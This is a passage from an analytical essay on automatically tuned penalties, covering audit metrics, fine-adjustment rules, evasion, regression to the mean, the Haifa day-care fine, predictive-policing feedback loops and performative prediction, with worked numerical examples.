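The IRS also had trouble with the measure it used to judge its own audit selections, the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. A low rate is supposed to show that the agency is auditing the right people. But GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, points out that the IRS counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer fails to answer its letters. People who move often or have trouble dealing with officials therefore make the system look accurate. Since the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it may seek out people who don't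 reply. GAO recommended also calculating the rate without these cases, and the IRS agreed.

The IRS has since changed course. It started 53 per cent fewer audits of people claiming the credit in the 2024 fiscal year and designed two trials of new selection models, one of which tests the idea of pursuing business expenses. But *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that the agency had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. IRS managers said they would use the published estimates as a baseline. The IRS division that estimates taxpayers' race for this purpose has also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

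### How people respond to the objective

The audit simulations assume that taxpayers would have filed the same returns whatever the IRS was looking for. Penn and Patty (2023), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, drop this assumption. In their mathematical model, each person decides whether to comply, and complying is more burdensome for some people than for others. The designer of the system sees only a signal of each decision, which is correct with probability *q*, and chooses how closely to follow that signal when assigning rewards and penalties. Everyone knows the designer's rule before deciding.

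If the designer always follows the signal, a person who complies is rewarded with probability *q* and a person who does not with probability 1 − *q*. Let *r* be the difference in money between reward and penalty. Complying is then worth

r × (2q − 1),

and everyone whose cost is lower than this complies. With a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time and 100 dollars at stake, complying is worth 60 dollars. If the designer ignores the signal, it is worth nothing, and the only people who comply are those who would have done so anyway.

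The designer's aim affects how people behave. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) expresses the possible aims as scores. A designer who wants accuracy gets a point for every person the system classifies correctly, while one who wants compliance gets a point for every person who complies, even if the system then penalises that person by mistake.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 drivers would keep to the speed limit without any fines, that fines would raise this to 97, and that the cameras classify 80 per cent of drivers correctly. The city can either fine everyone the cameras flag or fine nobody. If it fines nobody, and so treats everyone as law-abiding, it is right about 90 drivers. If it follows the cameras, it is right about only 80. A city that measures success by accuracy will therefore fine nobody and accept ten speeders. A city that measures success by compliance will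 follow the cameras and have only three speeders, but it will fine about 19 law-abiding drivers and only two speeders.

*Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance* (2025) proves that the rule that best encourages effort is "almost certainly" different from the rule that most accurately rewards the people who made an effort, so the conflict between the two aims does not depend on a particular choice of numbers. The most accurate rule, unlike the best rule for compliance, depends on how many people the designer expects to comply, because the same signal is weaker evidence of an offence when offences are rare.

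Some designers may not want compliance. Penn and Patty's *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) defines a predatory designer as one who wants people to break the rule and be penalised for it, as a city dependent on fines might. The paper shows that if the stakes are high enough, a designer can produce almost any level of compliance just by choosing how to classify people.

One version of the model contains a check on this power. In it, voters choose the size of the rewards and penalties, and the penalties pay for the rewards. Every rule that uses the signal then leads to the same level of compliance, the one the median voter prefers. If the designer's aims are too far from the voters', the voters can disable the system by reducing the stakes to zero. This result assumes an idealised electorate, and nobody has tested it on a real penalty. Still, it suggests caution about learning regulators,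 because software that chooses the size of the penalty as well as who pays it removes the control that voters have in the model.

### Sentences chosen only to prevent reoffending

The 19 careful drivers are an example of what economists call an omitted payoff, something that matters to the people making a decision but is missing from the outcome they measure. In sentencing, the obvious omitted payoff is proportion. Suppose that a shoplifter has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, that each month in prison lowers it by one percentage point, and that the offence deserves *d* months. Lawmakers who care about both aims would want the sentence *m* that minimises

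(60 − m) + w × (m − d)²,

where *w* is the weight they give to proportion. The answer is

m = d + 1 / (2w).

If the offence deserves three months and *w* is 0.25, the sentence is five months. As *w* gets smaller, the sentence grows, and a system designed only to reduce reoffending, for which *w* is zero, will impose the longest sentence the law allows. The same system might release a murderer at once if it predicted that he was unlikely to reoffend.

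Omitted payoffs also complicate comparisons between software and judges. If a judge accepts some extra reoffending to keep a sentence fair, software that doesn't account for fairness will beat the judge on reoffending, and the judge will look incompetent. In their 2018 study of bail, Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether their algorithm's gains worsened other outcomes judges might care about, including violent crime and racial disparities. They found that it could improve on the judges there too. Such a check works only for aims recorded as data, which excludes what an offender deserved.

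Defenders of automation can reply that judges also have objectives, which they rarely state and apply inconsistently. In an experiment that Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published in 1974, fifty federal judges in the north-eastern United States read the same twenty case files and said what sentences they would impose. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. An automated system with an explicit objective would at least treat identical cases alike, and people could read the objective and argue about it.

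This is a good reason to write objectives down, but it does not justify leaving proportion out of them. Judges who disagree about how much punishment an offence deserves all still consider that question, and a defendant who draws an unusually harsh judge may be able to appeal to others who weigh it differently. If the objective omits proportion, a consistent system will repeat that mistake in every case.

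## How the adjustment rule sets the penalty

After choosing an outcome to measure, the designers of a tuned penalty need a rule that turns each measurement into the next penalty. One of the simplest changes the fine in proportion to how far the last count missed its target:

next fine = current fine + step × (recorded violations − target).

The step determines how much the fine changes. The fine rises when the count is above the target, falls when the count is below it, and stays the same only when the two are equal.

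### Tracing the rule over two years

Suppose that drivers' gains from speeding on a given trip are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, and that the cameras catch one speeder in five. At a fine of 100 dollars, the expected penalty is 20 dollars, so everyone who gains more than that will speed. That is 80 per cent of drivers, and the cameras record a fifth of them, or 16 per cent of all drivers. Each 25 dollars added to the fine lowers the recorded share by one percentage point. If the city's target is 12 per cent, a fine of 200 dollars will meet it.

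The table shows the fine over eight quarters. The first two versions of the rule use the count from the quarter that has just ended. In the third, the count arrives a quarter late.

| Quarter | Step of $10 per point | Step of $25 per point | Step of $25, count a quarter late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $140 | $200 | $200 |
| 3 | $164 | $200 | $300 |
| 4 | $178 | $200 | $300 |
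| 5 | $187 | $200 | $200 |
| 6 | $192 | $200 | $100 |
| 7 | $195 | $200 | $100 |
| 8 | $197 | $200 | $200 |

With the small step, the fine rises gradually towards 200 dollars. With the larger step, it reaches 200 dollars at once, but only if the count is up to date. When the count is late, the city sets the third quarter's fine using figures from the first, when the fine was still 100 dollars, so it raises the fine again even though the first increase had already met the target. By the time the low counts arrive, the fine has been too high for two quarters, and the city then cuts it too far. The fine keeps swinging between 100 and 300 dollars, and a driver caught in the fourth quarter pays three times as much as one caught six months later for the same offence. Any larger step makes the swings grow until they reach whatever limits the law sets. With up-to-date counts, the swings would grow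 only if the step were above 50 dollars.

Delays can come from drivers as well as from paperwork. Queensland, Australia, raised its speeding fines sharply in July 2022, after several months of publicity. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, mention a government survey taken a year later, in which two thirds of drivers could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket. If people respond to the penalty they believe is in force, this quarter's count partly reflects an earlier penalty, however fast the cameras report. A cautious designer would change the fine in small steps at long intervals, although this would also make it slower to correct a fine that was wrong to begin with.

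If drivers did not respond and the recorded share stayed at 16 per cent, even the small step would add 40 dollars to the fine every quarter until it reached the legal maximum.

### Why optimisers choose the highest fine

A rule with a target can stop raising the fine once it meets the target. A learning regulator designed to minimise recorded violations would keep raising it, because in this example every extra dollar lowers the count a little further. It would stop only at 500 dollars, where the expected penalty equals the largest gain any driver gets from speeding, or at the legal maximum if that is lower.

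Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024) prove a more general version in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*. They model an administrator who sends a limited number of officers to places where people might break a rule, such as university car parks where drivers might not buy a permit. For most of the paper, the fine is fixed and the administrator chooses only where to send the officers. In an appendix, the administrator can also choose the fine from a permitted range.

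Let *d* be what a person gains by breaking the rule, *k* the fine, and σ the chance that an officer is there to check. Someone who is caught pays the fine and loses the gain, so it pays to break the rule only if (1 − σ) × d is greater than σ × k, which means

σ < d / (d + k).

If the gain is 10 dollars and the fine is 40, officers must check a car park 20 per cent of the time to deter everyone there, so one officer can cover five car parks. If the fine is 90 dollars, they need to check only 10 per cent of the time, so one officer can cover ten. A higher fine never requires more officers, so the maximum fine is always the best choice for an administrator who wants to prevent violations.

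Like the administrator who wants to stop violations, one who wants revenue chooses the highest fine. This is more surprising, because the revenue depends on violations continuing. The administrator can keep a high fine from deterring them by reducing the checks until breaking the rule is just worthwhile again. With a fine of 40 dollars and checks 20 per cent of the time, each driver without a permit pays 8 dollars on average. With a fine of 90 dollars and checks 10 per cent of the time, each pays 9 dollars on average, and the checks take half as many officers. Jalota and colleagues show that both administrators still choose the highest fine when each location can have its own.

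Becker's model led to the same extreme for people indifferent to risk. Both results depend on what the models leave out. In the car-park model, officers never fine an innocent driver, everybody can afford the fine, nobody can hide, and each person has only one offence to choose from.

### Equal fines for unequal offences

This last assumption hides a problem that the economist George Stigler raised soon after Becker's essay appeared. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published in 1970), he pointed out that a law that punishes both minor assault and murder with death gives someone who has committed an assault no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence, which is the extra discouragement from committing the worse of two offences.

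The effect also appears with ordinary fines. Suppose a driver gains 20 dollars by going 10 kilometres an hour over the limit and 35 dollars by going 30 over, on a road where cameras catch one speeder in five. If the fines are 50 and 150 dollars, the expected penalties are 10 and 30 dollars. The driver chooses the lower speed because it leaves a net gain of 10 dollars, compared with 5 at the higher speed. If an optimiser then sets both fines at a legal maximum of 150 dollars, the lower speed brings an expected loss of 10 dollars while the higher speed still brings a gain of 5, so the driver goes faster. Drivers who gain less than 30 dollars from either speed stop speeding. The total count of speeders falls, but it doesn't reflect that some of those who remain have become more dangerous.

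Stigler concluded that expected penalties must rise with the size of the offence. He added that doubling or halving an otherwise suitable schedule of penalties also distorts people's choices, so an adjustment rule can still distort them even if it multiplies every fine by the same factor.

According to *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, the argument for graded penalties assumes that general enforcement gives every offence the same chance of detection. If the authority can direct its effort at particular offences, the best penalties are equal, presumably because it can deter the worse ones by watching for them more closely. A speed camera is a clear case of general enforcement. It catches a car going 10 over the limit as easily as one going 30 over, so any extra deterrence for the faster driver has to come from the fine. After the 2022 reform, Queensland's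 fines rose with speed, from 287 Australian dollars for up to 10 kilometres an hour over the limit to 1,653 for more than 40 over.

### When hiding becomes cheaper than paying

Drivers can also respond to a higher fine by making themselves harder to catch. Suppose the drivers in the earlier example, whose gains from speeding range evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, can now fit a plate cover that defeats the cameras and costs 30 dollars a trip. At a fine of 100 dollars, nobody buys one, because the expected penalty is only 20 dollars. As before, 80 per cent of drivers speed and the cameras record 16 per cent. At a fine of 149 dollars, the expected penalty is just under 30 dollars, so there is still no reason to buy a cover, and the higher fine reduces speeding as the city wanted, with about 70 per cent of drivers speeding and the cameras recording about 14 per cent.

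At a fine of 160 dollars, the expected penalty is 32 dollars, and every speeder switches to a cover. Speeding now costs 30 dollars a trip, so 70 per cent of drivers still speed, but the cameras record none of them and the system reports complete success. Raising the fine further changes nothing, since nobody pays it. The city's income from fines has dropped to zero, as it would have if everyone had slowed down, so the failure doesn't show in the accounts either. An hour of roadside checks with a speed gun would detect it.

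If the city's target is zero violations, it has now met the target, and the adjustment rule leaves the fine unchanged. If the target is 12 per cent and the step is 10 dollars, the fine rises from 100 to 140 to 164, at which point the count drops to zero. Because zero is far below the target, the rule cuts the fine to 44. Drivers then remove the covers, 91 per cent of drivers speed, and the fine starts to climb again. After three more increases, drivers put the covers back on. A learning regulator that minimised the count would find that any fine above 150 dollars brings the count to zero, and would keep the fine above that level.

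The example is extreme because every driver has the same easy way to hide and uses it as soon as it leaves them better off. Evidence from Queensland shows a milder form of evasion. The registered owner of a car there receives the camera's ticket but can transfer it by naming someone else as the driver. Naming the wrong person is a crime, but it can be tempting because a driver who collects 12 demerit points within three years may lose their licence. The 2022 reform raised fines for every speeding offence, but it raised the points only for drivers 11 or 12 kilometres an hour over the limit, from one point to three. Their fine also had the largest percentage increase, from 183 to 431 dollars.

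Gauriot and Wisniewska compared tickets from the 150 days before and after the change. For mobile cameras, which may photograph only the back of the car, transfers in the 11–12 band rose by 30 to 60 per cent. They found no comparable rise at other speeds, where only the fine had gone up, or for fixed cameras, which photograph the driver's face. The evidence is only suggestive. Their main method looks for a jump on the day of the reform, and its result was not statistically significant (p = 0.112), though it was with many other time windows. The records also don't show whether a transfer was honest. Before the reform, owners transferred fewer than 2 per cent of mobile-camera tickets, so even a rise of 60 per cent involves few drivers.

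A transferred ticket stays in the count of violations, unlike a ticket that a plate cover prevents. But it attaches the offence to the wrong person. This would distort a system that tuned penalties to reoffending, because an owner who passes on a ticket looks like a driver who has reformed. Partly for this reason, Gauriot and Wisniewska used only fixed cameras to select the drivers whose reoffending they measured. In the band where both the fine and the points rose, the share of drivers who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 35 per cent. Where only the fine rose, they found no effect. This fits Dušek and Traxler's finding on higher fines, although we can't tell from the reform what the extra points would have done without the higher fine.

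### Credit for an ordinary year

When a penalty is raised after an unusually bad year, as in Connecticut, it may be credited with an improvement that is only a return to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. An adjustment rule also lowers the fine after unusually good periods, so the lower fine may be wrongly blamed when results return to normal.

Suppose the city records 900, 1,000 or 1,100 violations a quarter with equal probability, whatever the fine. After a quarter with 1,100, the rule raises the fine, and the next count averages 1,000, which is 9 per cent lower. After a quarter with 900, the rule lowers the fine, and the next count averages 1,000, which is 11 per cent higher. Both changes seem to confirm that higher fines reduce speeding, although the fine has no effect. A learning regulator trained on this record without a correction would move towards high fines,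 and more quarters of such data would only make the false pattern look more reliable.

Researchers who study speed cameras have long dealt with this problem, because authorities tend to install cameras where there have been many crashes. Transport Scotland describes the danger of using the same years, typically three, both to choose a site for its bad record and as the "before" period in a comparison. Ideally the baseline would start after the decision to install the camera, but it rarely does.

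The usual correction, the empirical Bayes method, estimates the expected number of crashes at a site by combining its own record with a prediction for similar roads. If a junction had ten crashes in three years and similar junctions average four, giving the two figures equal weight produces an estimate of seven. If there are six crashes in the three years after the camera goes up, a simple comparison with the original ten gives a fall of 40 per cent. The corrected fall is one crash in seven, or 14 per cent.

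*Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) used this method on 223 cameras that Norway installed between 2000 and 2010, and also allowed for general trends, traffic volumes and changes in speed limits. Injury crashes fell by 22 per cent on the stretch from 100 metres before a camera to one kilometre after it. The cameras therefore seem to work, and regression to the mean mostly affects how large their effect appears. A University of Liverpool study, described in *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008), found a fall of 19 per cent after correcting for regression to the mean and 50 per cent without the correction. A system that only compared each site's crashes before and after installation would have used the larger number, and might have spent money on cameras when a different road improvement could have reduced crashes more.

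### Enforcers who watch less as fines rise

All the calculations for the city have held the chance of being caught at one in five. That is reasonable for a fixed camera, which keeps working whatever the fine is. But patrols, inspectors and mobile cameras cost money every day, and an authority may use them less once it has a stronger penalty.

Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) model this response mathematically in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*. The risk of violations switches at random between high and low, as when a new tax dodge appears and the authorities later close it. The enforcer can't see whether the risk is high or low, and people have opportunities to offend only when it is high. Monitoring and missed offences both cost money. A person with an opportunity takes it if the gain *b* exceeds the expected penalty, so the level of monitoring that just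 deters people is *b* divided by the penalty.

If an offence gains someone 30 dollars and the penalty is 100 dollars, the expected penalty equals the gain when the enforcer monitors 30 per cent of the time. An enforcer who could make a binding promise to monitor slightly more than that would stop all the offences. Without one, the enforcer would stop monitoring once nobody offended, because it would be a waste of money, and people would start offending again. The two sides instead settle at a point where the enforcer monitors 30 per cent of the time and just enough people offend to make this worth the cost. If lawmakers raise the penalty to 150 dollars, the enforcer monitors only 20 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty is still 30 dollars. The rate of offending also stays the same, because it depends on the cost of monitoring and the number of opportunities, not on the penalty.

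This enforcer ignores past data. Che and colleagues prove that a "myopic" enforcer, which uses earlier detections to estimate the current risk and monitors only when the estimate justifies the immediate cost, does no better in the long run. It gathers information only when monitoring is already worthwhile, so the information never reduces its losses. They say that higher penalties fail to reduce offending under this policy too. Their equations seem to allow some reduction, since the myopic enforcer's cutoff has to match a deterrence level that depends on the penalty. However, the enforcer's total loss from offences and monitoring does stay the same.

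The policy that restores the effect of penalties places a value on information. The enforcer continues some monitoring even when the risk looks low, to find out whether it has risen again. This is more monitoring than the immediate benefits justify, and people who expect it offend less. A higher penalty now reduces offending further, because the enforcer still wants to learn about the risk and so doesn't cut monitoring back all the way. The policy therefore serves the same purpose as a promise to keep monitoring, which the enforcer couldn't make.

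The advantage disappears if potential offenders can see the same detection data. They can then work out the enforcer's current estimate of the risk and adjust their behaviour, which leaves all three policies with the same losses. This is a problem for anyone who wants authorities to publish their enforcement records promptly. A legal minimum for inspections might work better, because it would bind the enforcer without relying on secrecy. The results are theorems about a simplified world, but they identify something an adjustment rule could easily miss. If the city cuts patrols each time the fine goes up, recorded violations will fall even if drivers behave as before.

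### The day-care fine

A fine may even encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop, which is worse than failing to discourage people or pushing them towards a different offence. This seems to have happened in a field experiment described in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late arrivals. Then six randomly selected centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time) for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

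| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with a fine and stayed high after they dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, such as whether a manager would refuse to keep the child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter charged for an hour, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. Another possibility is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers, and came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

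The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib in 2005, looked into how the researchers had gathered the experiment's data. He complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) with a new experiment in ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose after the fine began, and rose further when it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This makes the original result more credible, though the same two researchers ran both experiments, and their report on the second is only a short draft.

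Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) found more mixed results in a laboratory test, *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. They paid people in advance for a task. Those who didn't do it kept the money, but a partner had to do extra work. On average, people did as much of the task with no fine as with a low fine or one proportional to the extra work. But fines paid to the partner made the more considerate participants less likely to do their share and the more selfish ones more likely to. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, and so could not be seen as compensation, the considerate participants complied more. Speeding fines go to the state, not to the pedestrians whom speeders endanger, which is some reason to think legal fines are less likely to backfire than the day-care centres' fines were.

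Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that every fine has this effect, and they accepted that a very large one would probably have stopped the lateness. The Haifa fine also introduced a penalty where there had been none, whereas most tuning adjusts an existing one. But a city that extends fines to a new offence could face the same problem, and the adjustment rule would respond poorly. If the target were eight late pick-ups a week and the count were 16, the rule would raise the fine, perhaps many times, to fix a problem the fine had created. Going back to the old fine might not help either. The formula assumes that reversing a change in the fine also reverses its effect, but the Haifa parents were late more often after the fine was removed than while they were paying it.

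## How enforcement shapes the data it learns from

The adjustment rules described so far take the recorded count as given. But many offences are recorded only if an officer or a camera is present, so the count depends partly on where the authority chose to look. If the authority then uses earlier counts to decide where to send officers, the records can drift further from what people are doing.

In a hypothetical city, people offend equally often in two districts, Eastside and Westside, but the old records happen to contain 60 offences for Eastside and 40 for Westside. The city always sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds ten offences a day wherever it goes. After ten days, it has added 100 genuine offences to Eastside's records, so the totals are 160 and 40. A fine scaled to each district's recorded offences was one and a half times as high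 in Eastside as in Westside at the start, and is now four times as high.

The city could instead divide the patrol's time in proportion to the records. The patrol would then find six offences a day in Eastside and four in Westside, and after ten days the records would be 120 and 80. Eastside's share would stay at 60 percent instead of growing. The gap would also look more trustworthy, because twice as many offences would support it.

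### Drug records in Oakland

Police departments have used software to decide where to patrol for more than a decade, so most of what researchers know about this kind of feedback loop comes from policing. PredPol, an American company founded in 2012, became one of the largest vendors. Its published formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. The expected rate of crime in a small square of the map at time *t* is

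λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over past crimes recorded there at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast at once, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. On average, each crime triggers θ more. The formula contains nothing about how much time officers spent in the square, so it treats ten offences found in an hour like ten found in a month of constant patrols.

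In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated drug use across the city by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac had the algorithm choose places to patrol on each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

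That result involved no feedback, because the algorithm received only the historical records. Lum and Isaac then added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places kept rising relative to the rest of the city. The 20 per cent was an assumption about how much more crime officers would find, so the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise but not how strong it would be in a real city.

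### Balls in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically. In its model, an urn holds red balls for one district and black balls for another, in proportion to past records. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

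When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. If Eastside starts with 60 balls and Westside with 40, Eastside's long-run share will usually fall between 50 and 70 per cent. More patrols stabilise the share but don't bring it closer to the true value of 50 per cent.

The effect is more drastic when crime rates differ. If visits find crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the model eventually sends police only to the second. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime. One had about 57 per cent of the pair's estimated drug use, and the model eventually sent all the police there.

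Reports from residents weaken the loop because they still come from places that no officer visits. If the police give these reports and their own discoveries equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 57. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data before the software receives it. The police would keep each offence they discover in the data with a probability equal to the chance that they would have gone to the other district that day. In the example with divided patrols, they would keep 40 per cent of the six daily offences from Eastside and 60 per cent of the four from Westside, leaving 2.4 from each, which reflects the equal offending in the two districts. When the researchers applied this filter to PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts fluctuated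 around the right ratio instead of drifting.

The filter can't help if the patrol never visits Westside, because there are then no records from there to keep. Dividing offences by hours of patrol, a simpler correction that a city might try for its fines, fails for the same reason. Any such method requires some visits to places that the records give no reason to patrol. Ensign and colleagues also warn that their solution may stop working if discovered and reported crimes don't track the true crime rates.

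### Objections from the vendors

PredPol replied to this research that it doesn't use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its forecasts. Another vendor said that its software used property and violent crimes reported by victims. Lum answered one version of this objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, explaining that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But police usually learn of a burglary because the victim calls, which isn't true of most drug offences.

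Victims' reports have a different weakness, which is that people in some districts report less of the crime they experience. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey that asked residents of each district whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. The simulated software, which used only victims' reports, moved its predicted hot spots away from districts with much crime but little reporting and towards districts with high or medium crime and more reporting. A fine scaled to reported crime would likewise be highest where residents were most willing to call the police.

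A city also cannot safely guess which districts report the smallest share of their crimes. Research that Akpinar and colleagues review found that Americans reported 44 per cent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings of offender and victim. Neighbourhood disadvantage had no consistent link with reporting.

The vendors' other objection was that patrols prevent crime. The Oakland simulation assumed that more police means more recorded crime, but if a patrol scared off burglars, recorded crime would fall and the software would send officers somewhere else, so the loop would correct itself.

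### Patrols in real cities

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested this in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. For every shift, the software sent officers a map of high-risk boxes, each 500 feet square. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in the forecasts, which changed the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare places that appeared on the map with places of similar predicted risk that did not.

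Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per thousand boxes, or nearly 30 per cent, and did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. Traffic incidents appeared to increase, although the evidence for this is weak. The direction of the loop therefore depends on the offence. Patrols reduce the number of recorded crimes that victims report, but may increase the number of recorded offences that officers have to notice themselves. Speeding and most of the violations that inspectors find are of the second kind, so fines tuned to these counts are more exposed to a runaway loop than burglary forecasts are.

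Jabri also found that calls about shots fired increased in the boxes that officers received. Officers may have heard the shots, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. These calls were an input to PredPol's forecasts, so a deployed system's earlier predictions increased at least one part of its own data. The net effect on the forecasts is unclear because the other inputs were mostly serious crimes, which fell.

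The effect on racial disparities is disputed. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler describe a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received maps made by an algorithm on some days and by a human analyst on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests and recorded crime both roughly doubled in the areas the algorithm marked, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded the predictive policing company PredPol. The trial compared the algorithm only with analysts, so it could not detect a bias that both shared, and Brantingham and colleagues say it does not settle whether the arrests themselves were biased.

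Jabri compared boxes on the map with similar boxes left off it and found larger disparities. In and around the boxes on the map, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while those of Black people did not. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, a common difficulty. When Gizmodo investigated PredPol's forecasts, it could not establish whether officers had spent time in the predicted areas. The few police departments that answered either couldn't recall or said that no arrests had resulted.

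Neither study followed a city long enough to see records build up over years, so the long-run evidence still comes from simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. The software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so the older method might prove fairer over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland. A feedback loop amplifies the imbalance already in the records, which differs from city to city.

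Late data can cause problems even without any imbalance, as they did for the speeding fine. In the model from *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026), police stabilise crime when they receive data promptly, but late data lead to cycles of over- and under-enforcement.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Patrols mostly change what the authority sees, but a penalty can also change what people do. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, and the higher rate makes the default more likely.

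In an ordinary prediction problem, the designer looks for the rule that makes the smallest errors on a fixed population. In a performative one, each rule θ produces its own population, D(θ). Designers usually respond to changing data by retraining the software on the latest results, which changes the rule and therefore the population again. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the population it produces, in which case retraining gives back the same rule.

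A court surcharge shows why stability is not enough. Suppose that 10 per cent of defendants would miss a payment if there were no surcharge. The court adds one in proportion to the predicted rate of missed payments, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads another half a per cent of defendants to miss a payment. The software starts by predicting 10 per cent, and 15 per cent miss a payment. After retraining, it predicts 15, and 17.5 per cent miss one. The next results are 18.75 and about 19.4, and the process settles where

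p = 10 + ½p,

which is 20 per cent. The forecast is now exactly right, and more retraining changes nothing. Yet half of the missed payments happen only because of the surcharge. An auditor who checked the software's accuracy would find no fault with it.

If each point of predicted risk caused more than one point of missed payments, the figure would keep climbing until it reached some limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the rule and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape, and that it can fail to converge otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously reach stability however the population responds, provided that, over time, their average error is no worse than that of the best fixed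 rule on the same data.

A stable rule may not be the best at prediction. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. With illustrative numbers in their formula, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time after a neutral forecast of 50 per cent, and each point added to the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. But a forecast of 83 per cent has a smaller average squared error. It is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

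A system that sets penalties and is judged by how well it predicts reoffending could improve its score in the same way as in the coin example, by making the people it considers risky more certain to reoffend. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under fairly strict conditions, the stable rules are close to the rule that predicts best. This is reassuring about the size of the prediction errors, but it doesn't show whether any of these rules serves the purpose of the law.

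### When a penalty changes who gets charged

An offence usually passes through several people's hands before it becomes a conviction, and each of them may take the penalty into account. The number of recorded convictions is

offences × share reported × share charged × share convicted.

If people commit 1,000 offences, witnesses report half, officers charge 80 per cent of those reported and courts convict 75 per cent of those charged, there are 300 convictions. Suppose lawmakers then double the penalty and people offend just as often. Some witnesses don't want to ruin a neighbour, so reporting falls to 45 per cent. Some officers give a warning instead, so charging falls to 70 per cent. Courts require stronger proof, so the conviction rate also falls to 70 per cent. Convictions drop by more than a quarter, to about 220, and an adjustment rule would treat that drop as deterrence. The shares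 could also rise, for instance if a well-publicised penalty led witnesses to take the offence more seriously.

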